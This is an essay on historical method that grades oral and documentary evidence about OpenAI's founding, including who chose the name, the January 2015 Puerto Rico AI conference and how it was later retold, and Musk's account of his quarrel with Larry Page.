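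An interviewer should show a witness documents only after the witness has given an account from memory. Once the witness has read an old email, neither of them can tell how much of the next answer comes from memory. But documents are also excellent cues and may bring back memories that no question would have prompted, so they are still worth showing afterward.

The interviewer should state on the recording which document the witness is looking at. Suppose a founder says a meeting took place in the spring, reads an email dated 9 October, and then says it was in the autumn. Anyone who sees only the second answer will think the founder's memory agrees with the email.

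Witnesses should also speak separately, to limit memory conformity. It is usually far too late for that with an organisation's founders, but an interviewer can still ask each of them whom they have discussed the event with and what they have read about it. Few podcast hosts ask, although the answers would help a historian decide how much to trust the interview.

The published transcript may differ from what the witness said. At Good's institute, the interviewer tidies the text and marks which "hems and haws" to remove. The interviewee can then polish the wording and cut a passage that is too critical of a colleague. This editing is fair to people who have given their time, but it removes hesitations that can be a sign of error. A historian relying on a particular sentence should listen to the recording.

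### A procedure for checking an account

A hypothetical founder named Anna tells an interviewer, "In March 2015 I persuaded Ben over dinner to start the laboratory, because I was worried about safety." A historian could check her account in seven steps.

1. Split the account into single claims. Anna's sentence contains at least five: that she and Ben had dinner, that it was in March 2015, that she proposed the laboratory, that she changed Ben's mind, and that safety was her reason. She could be right about the dinner and wrong about everything else.

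2. Find the earliest telling of each claim. The interview may be from 2025, but perhaps Anna also told the story to a student newspaper in 2016. The earlier version has had less time to change, and she gave it before she knew how the laboratory would turn out.

3. Put all the tellings in order of date, and note who was listening each time. The order shows when a detail first appears. If Anna did not mention safety until 2023, something in 2023 may have prompted it. She may also simply have met the first interviewer who asked.

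4. Trace who learned the story from whom. Ben's account may match Anna's because he was there, or because he read her interview. Books and articles need the same treatment, since many of them cite each other and eventually lead back to one conversation with one person.

5. Find the document nearest to the event. Nearest means close in time, and written by someone in a position to know. Its date needs checking too. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, one email carries the time 10:12 and Musk appears to have forwarded it at 8:18 the same morning. The first time is in US Central Time and the second is presumably in Pacific Time, so he forwarded it six minutes after it was sent.

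6. Ask what that document could show. A calendar entry for dinner with Ben is good evidence that they planned to eat together, but no evidence of what they talked about. A missing record matters only if someone would normally have made one. Franck and Hertz did not mention Bohr in their 1914 article, for example, which fits Franck's memory that he had not heard of the model. It would also fit if he had heard of it and thought it irrelevant.

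7. Grade each claim separately, and resist the urge to grade the witness.

Five grades are enough for most purposes:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Documented | A contemporaneous document that could show the point does show it. |
| Corroborated | No document shows it, but independent witnesses agree. |
| Unconfirmed | It rests on one person's recollection, or on several that may share a source. |
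| Contested | Good sources point in different directions. |
| Contradicted | A source that could show the point shows that the claim is wrong, and nothing comparable supports it. |

Most claims about private conversations will end up unconfirmed, which does not mean they are false. Anna may be the only living person who remembers the dinner, and she may remember it accurately.

### Why two witnesses can count as one

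*Independent corroboration* is agreement on a point between sources that did not learn it from each other or from a common source. An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters.

Suppose Anna also says she chose the laboratory's name, and a historian who has not yet heard from anyone else thinks she is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose too that a colleague who was present would confirm her claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, 50 claims would be true and 50 false. The colleague would confirm 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, so a claim with one confirmation would have a 40 in 50 chance of being true.

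| Who confirms the claim | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Chance that a confirmed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Two colleagues, independently | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| Two colleagues, the second always repeating the first | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Two colleagues, the second repeating the first half the time | 36 | 6 | 86% |

An independent second colleague would catch most of the first one's mistakes, confirming only 2 of the 10 false claims that the first confirmed. A colleague who repeats what the first one said would catch none, and even ten of them would leave the chance that a confirmed claim is true at 80%.

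Nobody knows the real percentages for the founders of an AI laboratory, but the halfway case is probably the most realistic, because colleagues usually remember some things themselves and have picked up the rest from each other.

The same problem arises with documents. OpenAI sued Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had been using the name "Open AI", over the trademark, and Ravine had to show that people had used his websites. For one of them, a message board, his only evidence of use was 40 comments posted by one of his own employees. Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, also heard this case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), she noted that the witnesses who described people using his products were all his former employees, friends or investors in his litigation.

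People can also agree because they coordinated beforehand. In March 2016 a *Wired* fact-checker sent Brockman some questions, including whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Before replying, Brockman sent Musk his draft answers to make sure they matched what Musk would say, and Musk replied "Sounds good". Most organisations do this, and it isn't sinister, but a historian who found the two men telling reporters the same thing that spring should count their accounts as one statement.

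Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. Two former employees who have forgotten who chose the name might each guess that it was the most famous founder. Neither copied the other, but their errors have a common cause, so the calculation for independent witnesses doesn't apply.

### Who named OpenAI?

The naming of OpenAI is a small question with a fair amount of evidence, so it is a good test of the procedure. It also mattered in court, where Musk told the jury that "open" stood for open source, meaning software that anyone may inspect and reuse, and complained that OpenAI had stopped releasing its work that way.

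#### Musk's accounts

Musk described the naming of OpenAI twice on 28 April 2026, his first day on the stand. According to The Verge reporters' log from the courtroom, he first said the name came about "as the result of discussions with Greg, Sam, and Ilya". He said the group had considered a few names, and OpenAI was the one he thought made sense. Later that day, while listing what he had done for the company, he said, "I came up with the idea, the name". He repeated the claim about the name under cross-examination the next day.

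These statements can all be true. Musk could have proposed the name during the discussions, and people sometimes say they "came up with" a name when they picked it from a list. But he credited four people in the first statement, when he was describing how the group worked, and only himself in the later ones, when he was describing his own contribution. One would expect this kind of difference from anybody.

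Musk had told the story before he told it in court. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source, and complained that it had become closed and devoted to profit. But this was still more than seven years after the naming, and he already had a quarrel with the company.

#### The emails

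The surviving emails narrow down when the founders chose the name:

| Date | What the founders wrote |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Altman calls the planned laboratory "YC AI", after Y Combinator. Musk replies that it should be independent. |
| 22 November 2015 | Brockman tells Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever are thinking about new names, and asks for his ideas. |
| November 2015 | Musk and Altman discuss "Freemind", "Axon" and names related to Alan Turing. |
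| 8 December 2015 | Musk sends Altman a draft announcement that begins with the name "OpenAI". |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever explains what he takes "Open" to mean, and Musk agrees. |

Musk's favourite name in November was apparently Freemind. According to Digital Today, citing Business Insider, he liked it as a philosophical answer to DeepMind, whose approach he compared to the ring that rules all the others in *The Lord of the Rings*. Altman thought it a little too close to "DeepMind" and suggested Axon. Musk worried that Axon would remind people of Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, or suggest that the laboratory was only imitating the human brain. Altman then warmed to Freemind, and also suggested a name honouring Turing, the British computing pioneer. Musk was open to that but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person,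 because it "sounds too much like we are replacing humans".

Musk also considered "Freeman", which reminded him of the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk considered calling OpenAI Freeman*.

The founders therefore seem to have settled on the name OpenAI in the 16 days between Brockman's request and Musk's draft of 8 December. Musk was certainly involved in the search for a name, and may have started it by insisting that the laboratory shouldn't look like part of Y Combinator. But none of these emails shows who first suggested "OpenAI". The draft proves only that Musk was using the name by then, and his enthusiasm for Freemind doesn't rule out that he came up with OpenAI.

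#### What "Open" meant

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published version wrote to warn Musk that releasing powerful AI to everyone could be dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

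This counts against the idea that the founders all understood the name as a permanent commitment to open source. It is weaker evidence of what Musk himself took the name to mean when they chose it. His one-word reply may mean that he agreed with every sentence, or that he agreed with the general point and was too busy to discuss the details. The same exchange also contains evidence for his version, since the person who wrote to him had seen him and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in several recent interviews.

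At the end of Musk's first day of testimony, Gonzalez Rogers told OpenAI's lawyers that they seemed to be suggesting the company's name did not refer to open source, and that this might conflict with what OpenAI had said in another case. She advised them to talk to the law firm Quinn Emanuel and warned them not to take inconsistent positions in front of her. She did not name the other case, but she probably meant the one against Ravine, in which Quinn Emanuel filed a motion for OpenAI (2025).

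In the Ravine case, OpenAI accepted that its name was *descriptive*, which in trademark law means that it describes a feature of the product. The trademark office had called Ravine's version descriptive because "open" suggested that his website let the public share information freely. It would be awkward for OpenAI to rely on a similar meaning in one case and deny it in another, though "open" could also describe who benefits from the technology. Lawyers took these positions years later to win lawsuits, so the positions are poor evidence of what four people were thinking in 2015 and don't show which of them suggested the name.

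Ravine bought the web address open.ai in March 2015, months before the founders were looking for a name. The phrase was evidently not hard to think of, so more than one founder could have thought of it too, and each might now sincerely remember being first.

#### The grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The founders considered several names together. | Documented | Brockman's request and the emails about Freemind |
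| Musk took part in the search. | Documented | His emails to Altman |
| Musk was the first to propose "OpenAI". | Unconfirmed | Only his own later statements support it |
| "Open" stood for open source. | Contested | Musk's reply to Sutskever points one way and his interviews at the time point the other |

Further evidence could change the third grade. When Brockman asked for names on 22 November, he also sent a link to a draft of the announcement in Quip, an online editor. If the draft's revision history survives, it may show when "OpenAI" first appeared in the text and who typed it. Even that would not be conclusive, because the person typing could have been writing down a name someone else suggested by phone.

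### What is wrong with documents

The emails about the name are good evidence because nobody writing them expected them to matter to a jury. Many other documents from the same period were written with more thought for how they would look later.

People often write to persuade. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract top talent, and that they had to get the opening right because the press would quote it. The announcement is therefore excellent evidence of what the founders wanted recruits to believe and less direct evidence of what they privately planned, though the two may have been the same.

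Private emails can be just as calculated. Musk's lawyers showed the jury one in which Sutskever called him "the most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" and another in which Brockman said he learned something in every meeting with him. Both men had reason to keep Musk, a major donor, happy. They may have meant what they wrote, but a historian would learn more from what they wrote about him to other people.

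Short replies can be hard to interpret. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a long proposal that covered the laboratory's mission, its board, researchers' pay and which work to publish. Musk answered "Agree on all". Taken literally, this means he endorsed every item, but busy people often approve a plan without thinking hard about each part, and nobody can now tell which parts Musk had considered.

A journal is usually free of such tactics, but a single entry in Brockman's journal, or anyone else's, shows only what the writer thought that evening. Showing a settled view takes several entries written over weeks.

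Someone also chooses which documents the public sees. Musk's side put the Freemind emails into evidence. In December 2024 OpenAI published its own selection and wrote in a heading that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. The summary quotes his email of 20 November 2015, in which he called the structure less than optimal and suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. An ellipsis in the quotation replaces a sentence in which Musk gave his reason, that paying researchers in Y Combinator stock as well as a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives. OpenAI reproduced the original email below the summary, so it did not hide the sentence, but a reader who stopped at the summary would have missed what he was objecting to.

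A document may also be newer than it appears. When Ravine applied for his trademark, the office asked for proof that he was using the name by December 2015. He sent a picture of a website he had only just released, nine months after that date, in a version without date stamps. Gonzalez Rogers found that he had knowingly misled the office. This is probably rare with founders' emails, which usually exist in several people's accounts, but screenshots and undated notes deserve more suspicion.

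The largest gap in the documents is what people said but nobody wrote down. Brockman's email of 22 November begins by mentioning a phone call with Musk earlier that day. They could have discussed names on that call, but the only record of it is what Brockman chose to put in the email. A history based only on documents would give too much weight to what the founders settled in writing and miss most of what they settled by talking.

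Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and sometimes correct the written record. In *How Oral History Opens Up the Past*, Ockert (2019) describes interviewing television producers for her doctoral research and learning that the chain of command on one programme was quite different from the one reported in an academic journal article. Without the interviews, later historians would probably have trusted the article because it was in print.

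### Documents and memory in English courts

English judges have argued about how far to prefer documents to memory since *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute over investment advice. The judge, George Leggatt, drew on psychological research and wrote that people wrongly treat vivid and confident memories as accurate, and that they revise their memories whenever they recall them. He thought litigation made this worse, because witnesses usually want one side to win, and by the time of the trial they have read the documents and gone through several drafts of a statement with a lawyer.

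Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial case should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses remember people saying in meetings and conversations, and should work instead from the documents and from known or probable facts. He still thought cross-examination was useful, because it lets a court test the documents and learn about the witness's character, motives and working habits.

Other judges quoted the passage so often that it began to look like a rule. The Court of Appeal objected in *Kogan v Martin* (2019). Julia Kogan and Nicholas Martin had been living together while he worked on the script of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*, and they disagreed about whether she was a joint author. The trial judge relied on *Gestmin* and found for Martin. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and said that *Gestmin* had not laid down any general principle. A judge who knows that memory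 is fallible must still consider all the evidence, including what the parties remember.

At the second trial, in 2021, the court found that Kogan was a joint author after all, with a 20% share. Banks keep detailed records of their dealings with clients, so a judge in a case like *Gestmin* loses little by relying on documents. A couple discussing a script at home leave far fewer records, and relying on documents then favours whoever did the typing. The founding of OpenAI falls between the two cases. The founders emailed constantly, but they also met and telephoned, and the question of who suggested a name is much closer to *Kogan* than to *Gestmin*.

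When Ravine declared that he had not known he was doing anything wrong, Gonzalez Rogers held that the record from the time did not support him and that she did not have to accept a self-serving declaration. In *Musk v. Altman*, by contrast, she let the jury hear the founders in person.

The English courts have also tried to protect memories before a trial begins. Practice Direction 57AC, in force since April 2021, sets rules for witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which handle most large commercial disputes. It warns that memories can change without people noticing. Lawyers should ask open questions, avoid leading ones, and put the statement in the witness's own words with as few drafts as practicable. On important disputed points, witnesses should say how well they remember and whether documents have refreshed their memory. Each statement must also list the documents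 the witness looked at while preparing it.

These rules can't restore a memory that has already changed, and a witness may have reread the old emails many times before calling a lawyer. But the list of documents gives a reader some idea of which parts of a statement could have come from reading them. Witnesses at American trials don't have to file such a list, so the public doesn't know which of the 2015 emails Musk had reread before he told the jury how OpenAI got its name.

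## What happened at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and how has it been retold?

In the first days of January 2015, about 80 people met for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. Elon Musk gave a talk and later that month publicly promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The organiser, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI), published the programme, a group photograph and many of the speakers' slides, so we know a good deal about who came and what they planned to discuss. Their conversations are recorded almost entirely in later accounts.

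### The programme

The conference, officially titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from a reception on Friday 2 January to lunch on Monday 5 January. The fullest record is the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a web page that lists the schedule and organisers. The eleven-member scientific committee included DeepMind's three founders and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook.

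Most of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped organise the conference.

After four overview talks on Saturday morning, the conference had four main sessions of about three hours each:

| When | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | AI's economic benefits and its effect on jobs | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
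| Sunday morning | How and when anyone might create human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Sunday afternoon | Whether an "intelligence explosion" is science or fiction | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics for autonomous systems | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

One of the conference's four sessions was about an *intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that they soon far surpass people. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The other sessions dealt with jobs, forecasts and the law.

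### What nobody recorded

The organisers did not publicise the conference until it was over, and they invited no journalists. They announced that it would follow the Chatham House Rule, but FLI worded the rule more strictly than the usual ban on attribution, promising not to share anyone's talks or statements without their permission.

Thirteen of the 17 speakers let FLI post their slides. The page has no slides from Musk, Hassabis, or the lawyers Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. Historians of OpenAI and DeepMind would most like to know what Musk and Hassabis said, but those two may have spoken without slides. The slides also leave out the panel discussions, which filled much of each session. On both full days, the schedule included more than two hours after lunch for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", followed by 15 minutes for reporting back.

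Even the dates on the web pages of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) need checking. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) is dated 2 January 2015 but describes the whole event in the past tense, so someone probably entered the date of the conference instead of the date of writing. The page with the full programme is dated 12 October 2015, around the time FLI launched a new website, and FLI probably moved older material there. Both pages now end with a description of FLI that it added years later, so a reader could easily mistake a recent boast for something FLI wrote in 2015. FLI's list of events also gives 7 April as the end date of a five-day conference held in January 2019.

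### Was Sam Harris there?

Early in 2015, a post on an online forum listed Sam Harris, the author and podcaster, among the attendees. One reader was surprised, looked for him on FLI's list of participants and couldn't find him.

That list was probably the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a set of short biographies in alphabetical order. It leaves out Harris, who should come between the economist Robin Hanson and Hassabis, but he was at the conference. The caption to FLI's group photograph names him in the front row, beside the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, and the file name suggests that the picture dates from Sunday 4 January.

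At least five other people in the photograph have no biography on the list, including JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technology officer. Five people with biographies are missing from the photograph. They may have been elsewhere when it was taken, or may have accepted the invitation but not come. Horvitz and Norvig, who helped organise the conference, appear in neither the photograph nor the list.

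The caption names 79 people, which fits FLI's later figure of about 80. The photograph doesn't quite record a single moment, because Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, was behind the camera and was added later. The caption jokingly credits the edit to a colleague with "human-level intelligence".

The photograph and the list also matter for the history of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, appears in both, as does Paul Christiano, a doctoral student who later worked on safety at OpenAI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are not in either.

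### Where the open letter came from

The conference produced an open letter in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a longer document setting out research priorities. According to one participant's list of activities on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the letter circulated at the conference. That January, CSER (2015) wrote that the conference had "resulted in" the priorities paper.

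These descriptions are compatible if the organisers brought a draft and the participants revised it. But in CSER's version the experts worked out an agenda together, while the Oxford entry could equally describe people signing a text someone else had written. Dated drafts would show how much changed over the weekend.

### How the story changed

FLI's first reliably dated account of the conference is *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), a single paragraph from 11 January. Jesse Galef wrote that the conference aimed to identify research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. He did not claim that it had changed the field or call it a safety conference. The heading on the October page does call it a safety conference, but FLI could have written that heading after October.

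By the end of the year, FLI was describing a turning point. In the review *2015*, published on 31 December, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end of it "essentially everyone" had signed the letter. This compares the whole field of AI research with the people FLI had invited, several of whom already worked on safety. The letter did gather thousands of signatures, but over the months after the conference.

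Participants also slightly overstated their own roles. In December 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) described one of them as a "keynote speaker" in Puerto Rico. The programme lists overview talks, short talks and panels, but no keynotes. People often use the word loosely on CVs, so this may just be habit.

Tegmark told the story at length in the epilogue to his book *Life 3.0*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the conference comes after a visit to the Science Museum in London, where Tegmark was moved by the thought of machines replacing the people who had made so much progress. He resolved to devote himself to FLI and AI safety. He wrote that the goal in Puerto Rico was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", and the announcement of Musk's donation was the climax.

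That goal is close to the one Galef gave, since both involve agreeing on research, but Tegmark added a dispute for the conference to resolve, over how worried people should be. He may well have had this in mind in 2014 and left it out of the official description to avoid putting off the guests. However, he was writing after the letter and the grants had succeeded, when it was easier to see the weekend as the moment the mood changed, a kind of retelling that oral historians would recognise as composure.

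CSER (2017) called Puerto Rico a "landmark" when it reported on FLI's next big conference, at Asilomar in California. The forum post that mentioned Harris had used the same word two years earlier, so the label didn't come from hindsight. When FLI returned to Puerto Rico in 2019, CSER (2019) wrote that the intention was "now" to look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Participants at the 2015 conference had already spent most of the Sunday on human-level AI and what might follow it, but a reader of the 2019 account could conclude that they had dealt only with nearer problems.

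The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put Musk's name in the headline of its funding news in January 2015, but its shortest account of that year's grants doesn't mention him. That account, an entry in FLI's timeline *Our history*, describes the grants as the world's first peer-reviewed programme of their kind. The entry is one sentence long, which leaves little room for donors, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

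### When did Musk give the $10 million?

Musk could have agreed to the gift on one date, told the participants about it on another and announced it publicly on a third. Many accounts treat these as one event.

The public announcement dates to 15 January 2015, when the robotics news site Robohub published FLI's statement under Siegel's name as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). In it, Musk pointed to the leading researchers who had called AI safety important and said, "I'm today committing $10M". CSER reported the gift the same day and wrote that the announcement followed Musk's participation in the conference. The next day, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) that he had donated the money "yesterday".

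A week later, Galef (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that Musk "has decided to donate" and called the gift a pledge. Strictly speaking, newspapers that said he had "donated" $10 million were early, because he had only promised the money.

The accounts disagree about whether Musk announced the donation at the conference or after it. Conn wrote that he announced it at the end of the conference, which agrees with Tegmark's book. But GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which describes Open Philanthropy's grant to the same research programme, puts the announcement after the conference. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then running Open Philanthropy, and one of its staff, Howie Lempel, had been in Puerto Rico.

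| Account | When it was written | When Musk announced the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Galef | 11 January 2015 | No mention of a gift |
| Siegel | 15 January 2015 | "Today" |
| CSER | 15 January 2015 | After he took part in the conference |
| Conn | 31 December 2015 | At the end of the conference |
| GiveWell | After the conference | Following the conference |
| Tegmark, according to SuperSummary | 2017 | At the climax of the conference |

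The simplest explanation is that Musk told the participants about the gift privately on the last evening or the last morning, and that FLI waited about ten days to tell everyone else. That would make all six accounts accurate. It would also explain why Galef left the gift out on 11 January, even though most participants might already have known about it.

However, no document from the weekend confirms this. Conn's account adds little to Tegmark's, because both wrote for or about FLI, and Conn is neither in the photograph nor on the list of participants. She probably learned of the announcement from colleagues who were there. They could have merged two events ten days apart, which is easy to do when both are part of the same success. Under the grades used to check who named OpenAI, the public announcement on 15 January is documented, and the announcement to participants is unconfirmed but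 likely.

It is harder to establish when Musk agreed to give the money. He could have decided months earlier and waited for a good occasion, or decided at the conference. The word "today" in the public statement doesn't settle it, because people who write press statements choose such words to make news. His reference to all the researchers who had spoken up shows only that he, or whoever drafted the quotation, wrote it after researchers had signed the letter.

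The accounts agree on what happened to the money. FLI received nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July it announced 37 research teams that would share about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. When FLI gave £1 million to two institutes that month, Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) named Musk as the only funder in its headline and mentioned Open Philanthropy in the text. Anyone who later remembered only the headline would credit Musk with all the money.

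### A profile that moved the conference to 2014

*The Letter That Stopped Silicon Valley*, an online profile of Tegmark from November 2025, gives a second-hand account of the conference. It dates the event to January 2014, names the Future of Humanity Institute as the organiser and puts attendance at about 30. The programme, the photograph and CSER's report from the time contradict all three details.

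The wrong institute may be a case of source confusion, since the two institutes have similar names and several people from Oxford attended. The wrong year is the more serious error because it changes the explanation for Musk's gift. In the profile, Tegmark and others spend the months after Puerto Rico cultivating Musk's interest, and he makes the gift the following January. But FLI made the gift public ten days after the conference ended, so those months of persuasion could not have come between the two.

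The profile also describes Tegmark and Tallinn responding to the conference by refocusing FLI, an "existing organization". But FLI dates its founding to May 2014, four months after the profile's date for the conference, so a reader could spot that something was wrong without consulting any other source. The profile does give the right month for Musk's gift and the right number of research grants, which makes the rest look more reliable.

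### Was it the birthplace of AI alignment?

*AI alignment* is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. People sometimes call the Puerto Rico conference its birthplace. It is unclear who first did so, but the word "birthplace" does not appear in the accounts by Galef, Conn and CSER or in FLI's timeline entry for the conference.

The biographies participants supplied for the conference are good evidence against the claim, because they describe work that people were already doing. Nate Soares was studying "technical obstacles to aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His topics included *corrigibility*, the problem of building a system that does not resist correction, and value learning, in which a system works out what people want. His colleague Benja Fallenstein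 did mathematical research on "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same goal. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, had long been interested in systems that learn to share human values.

Some of this work was much older. János Kramár had visited MIRI's forerunner in 2010. Yudkowsky founded that forerunner in 2000, and Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* names him as one of the founders of the field. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who sat on a panel with Yudkowsky in Puerto Rico, had published an essay on superhuman AI in 1993. The field can't have begun at the conference, because its researchers arrived with projects already under way.

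A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Before 2015, most work on alignment took place at a few small institutes, and many AI researchers paid it little attention. In Puerto Rico, people from those institutes met the heads of DeepMind and some of the best-known AI academics, and within six months there was money for 37 teams. Conn quotes The Washington Post's view that 2015 was the year the movement went mainstream. Several guests may have first taken the subject seriously at the conference, so remembering it as the beginning could be accurate for them. Some of the new money went to existing groups, including the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that shared the £1 million, both of which had sent people to the conference.

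### Did OpenAI's launch destroy a spirit of cooperation?

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI in December 2015 had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation", a phrase quoted in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online discussion of the tweet. He added that the harm outweighed anything else the people involved had done in their lives.

He told a longer version on the Bankless podcast in 2023. In the *Full Transcript*, the hosts asked whether he had become less hopeful over the years. He described a conference about "looming risk of AI disaster" that Musk had attended, and said he had thought it might be the moment when powerful people finally noticed. He said the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He remembered crying late at night and then going back to work. In October 2025 he told the podcaster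 Ezra Klein, as Big Think reported, that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity probably wouldn't survive.

Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but Puerto Rico fits best, since he and Musk both took part in its session on the intelligence explosion. His description of the conference's subject fits that session much better than the rest of the programme. He also left out the open letter and Musk's $10 million, which came out of the conference far more directly than OpenAI did. Conn's review of the year, by contrast, did not mention OpenAI, although she wrote it about three weeks after OpenAI's launch and covered dozens of events.

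Yudkowsky's main objection was that a dangerous technology becomes more dangerous when everyone has it. In 2023 he compared OpenAI's plan to putting "a demon summoning circle in every household". Some people already had this worry about openness in 2015. *Should AI be open*, the Future of Life Institute's repost of an essay that appeared just after the launch, imagines people posting instructions for a nuclear weapon to every household in the world. The essay doesn't establish what Yudkowsky felt on the night of the launch, and his three accounts agree partly because they all come from him.

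He also said that Musk chose openness so that friends would stop calling him a Luddite, which is a claim about another man's private motive. In an interview at the launch, quoted in the same essay, Musk gave a different reason: "we want AI to be widespread". Musk might have had both reasons, or neither might have been the main one.

Records from 2015 do show people from competing companies working together. DeepMind's founders, a Google vice-president and a Microsoft researcher helped plan or attended the Puerto Rico conference. In July, Hassabis, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Horvitz and Norvig signed an open letter against autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In December, people from Microsoft, Facebook, DeepMind and China's Baidu discussed AI's effects on society at a symposium that FLI helped organise at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. FLI's *Highlights and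 impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) describes lively debate and a variety of views.

However, a company gives up very little by signing a letter or joining a panel. None of these records shows two laboratories agreeing to share safety research, slow down or hold back a dangerous result. In the 2021 discussion, one participant asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed. Another doubted that the companies would have cooperated much over the following six years even without OpenAI. A third replied that OpenAI had made a future agreement harder by creating a second leading laboratory and encouraging everyone to publish. That argument may be right, but it is about OpenAI's effect on later chances of cooperation and doesn't show that much cooperation had been forming in 2015.

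The cooperation documented in the records continued after the launch. In January 2017, people from universities and industry met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI, which more than 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to CSER. In his book, Tegmark counted OpenAI among the organisations that had advanced safety research between the two conferences. Although he and Yudkowsky had both been in Puerto Rico, within a few years Tegmark was telling a story of progress and Yudkowsky a story of defeat.

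The field already had rivalries before OpenAI. El Cronista's *Temer o no temer*, a Spanish-language article from about 2023, quotes someone who said that giant companies competing with each other had been missing from the earlier debates. The article adds that no document from 2015 onwards reflects a fear that technology companies would try to dominate the field. That may be true of published documents, but on 25 May 2015, less than five months after the conference, Altman wrote privately to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, predates the launch by more than six months, so at least one of OpenAI's founders was already thinking in terms of a race.

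## Did a quarrel with Larry Page lead to OpenAI?

In his email of 25 May 2015, Altman gave a practical reason for starting an AI laboratory: to get there before Google. Musk's reason is more personal. On 28 April 2026 he told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this an "oft-told story".

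The quarrel almost certainly happened, because Max Tegmark heard it and described it in a 2017 book. But different accounts place it in 2013, 2015 and 2017. If Tegmark was right that it took place in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had already agreed to his plan, so the quarrel could not have caused either.

### What Musk told the jury

Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he called this insane, and Page called him a speciesist. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk then asked what the opposite of Google would be and answered that it would be an open-source nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also said Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time.

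Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, placed the remark at a 2015 meeting. Musk may not have given that year himself. Roytburg defined "specieist" in almost the same words as a *New York Times* article from 2023, so she may have taken the date from there too. The trial transcript would show what he said.

### Earlier versions

Tegmark told the story in *Life 3.0*, two years after the event. He wrote that on 18 July 2015 he ran into Page at a party in Napa Valley given by Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. Later that night, Page and Musk had a long debate by the pool as more and more guests gathered to listen. Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds wouldn't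 destroy everything people care about. Tegmark wrote that Page "at times" accused Musk of being specieist for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were based on silicon.

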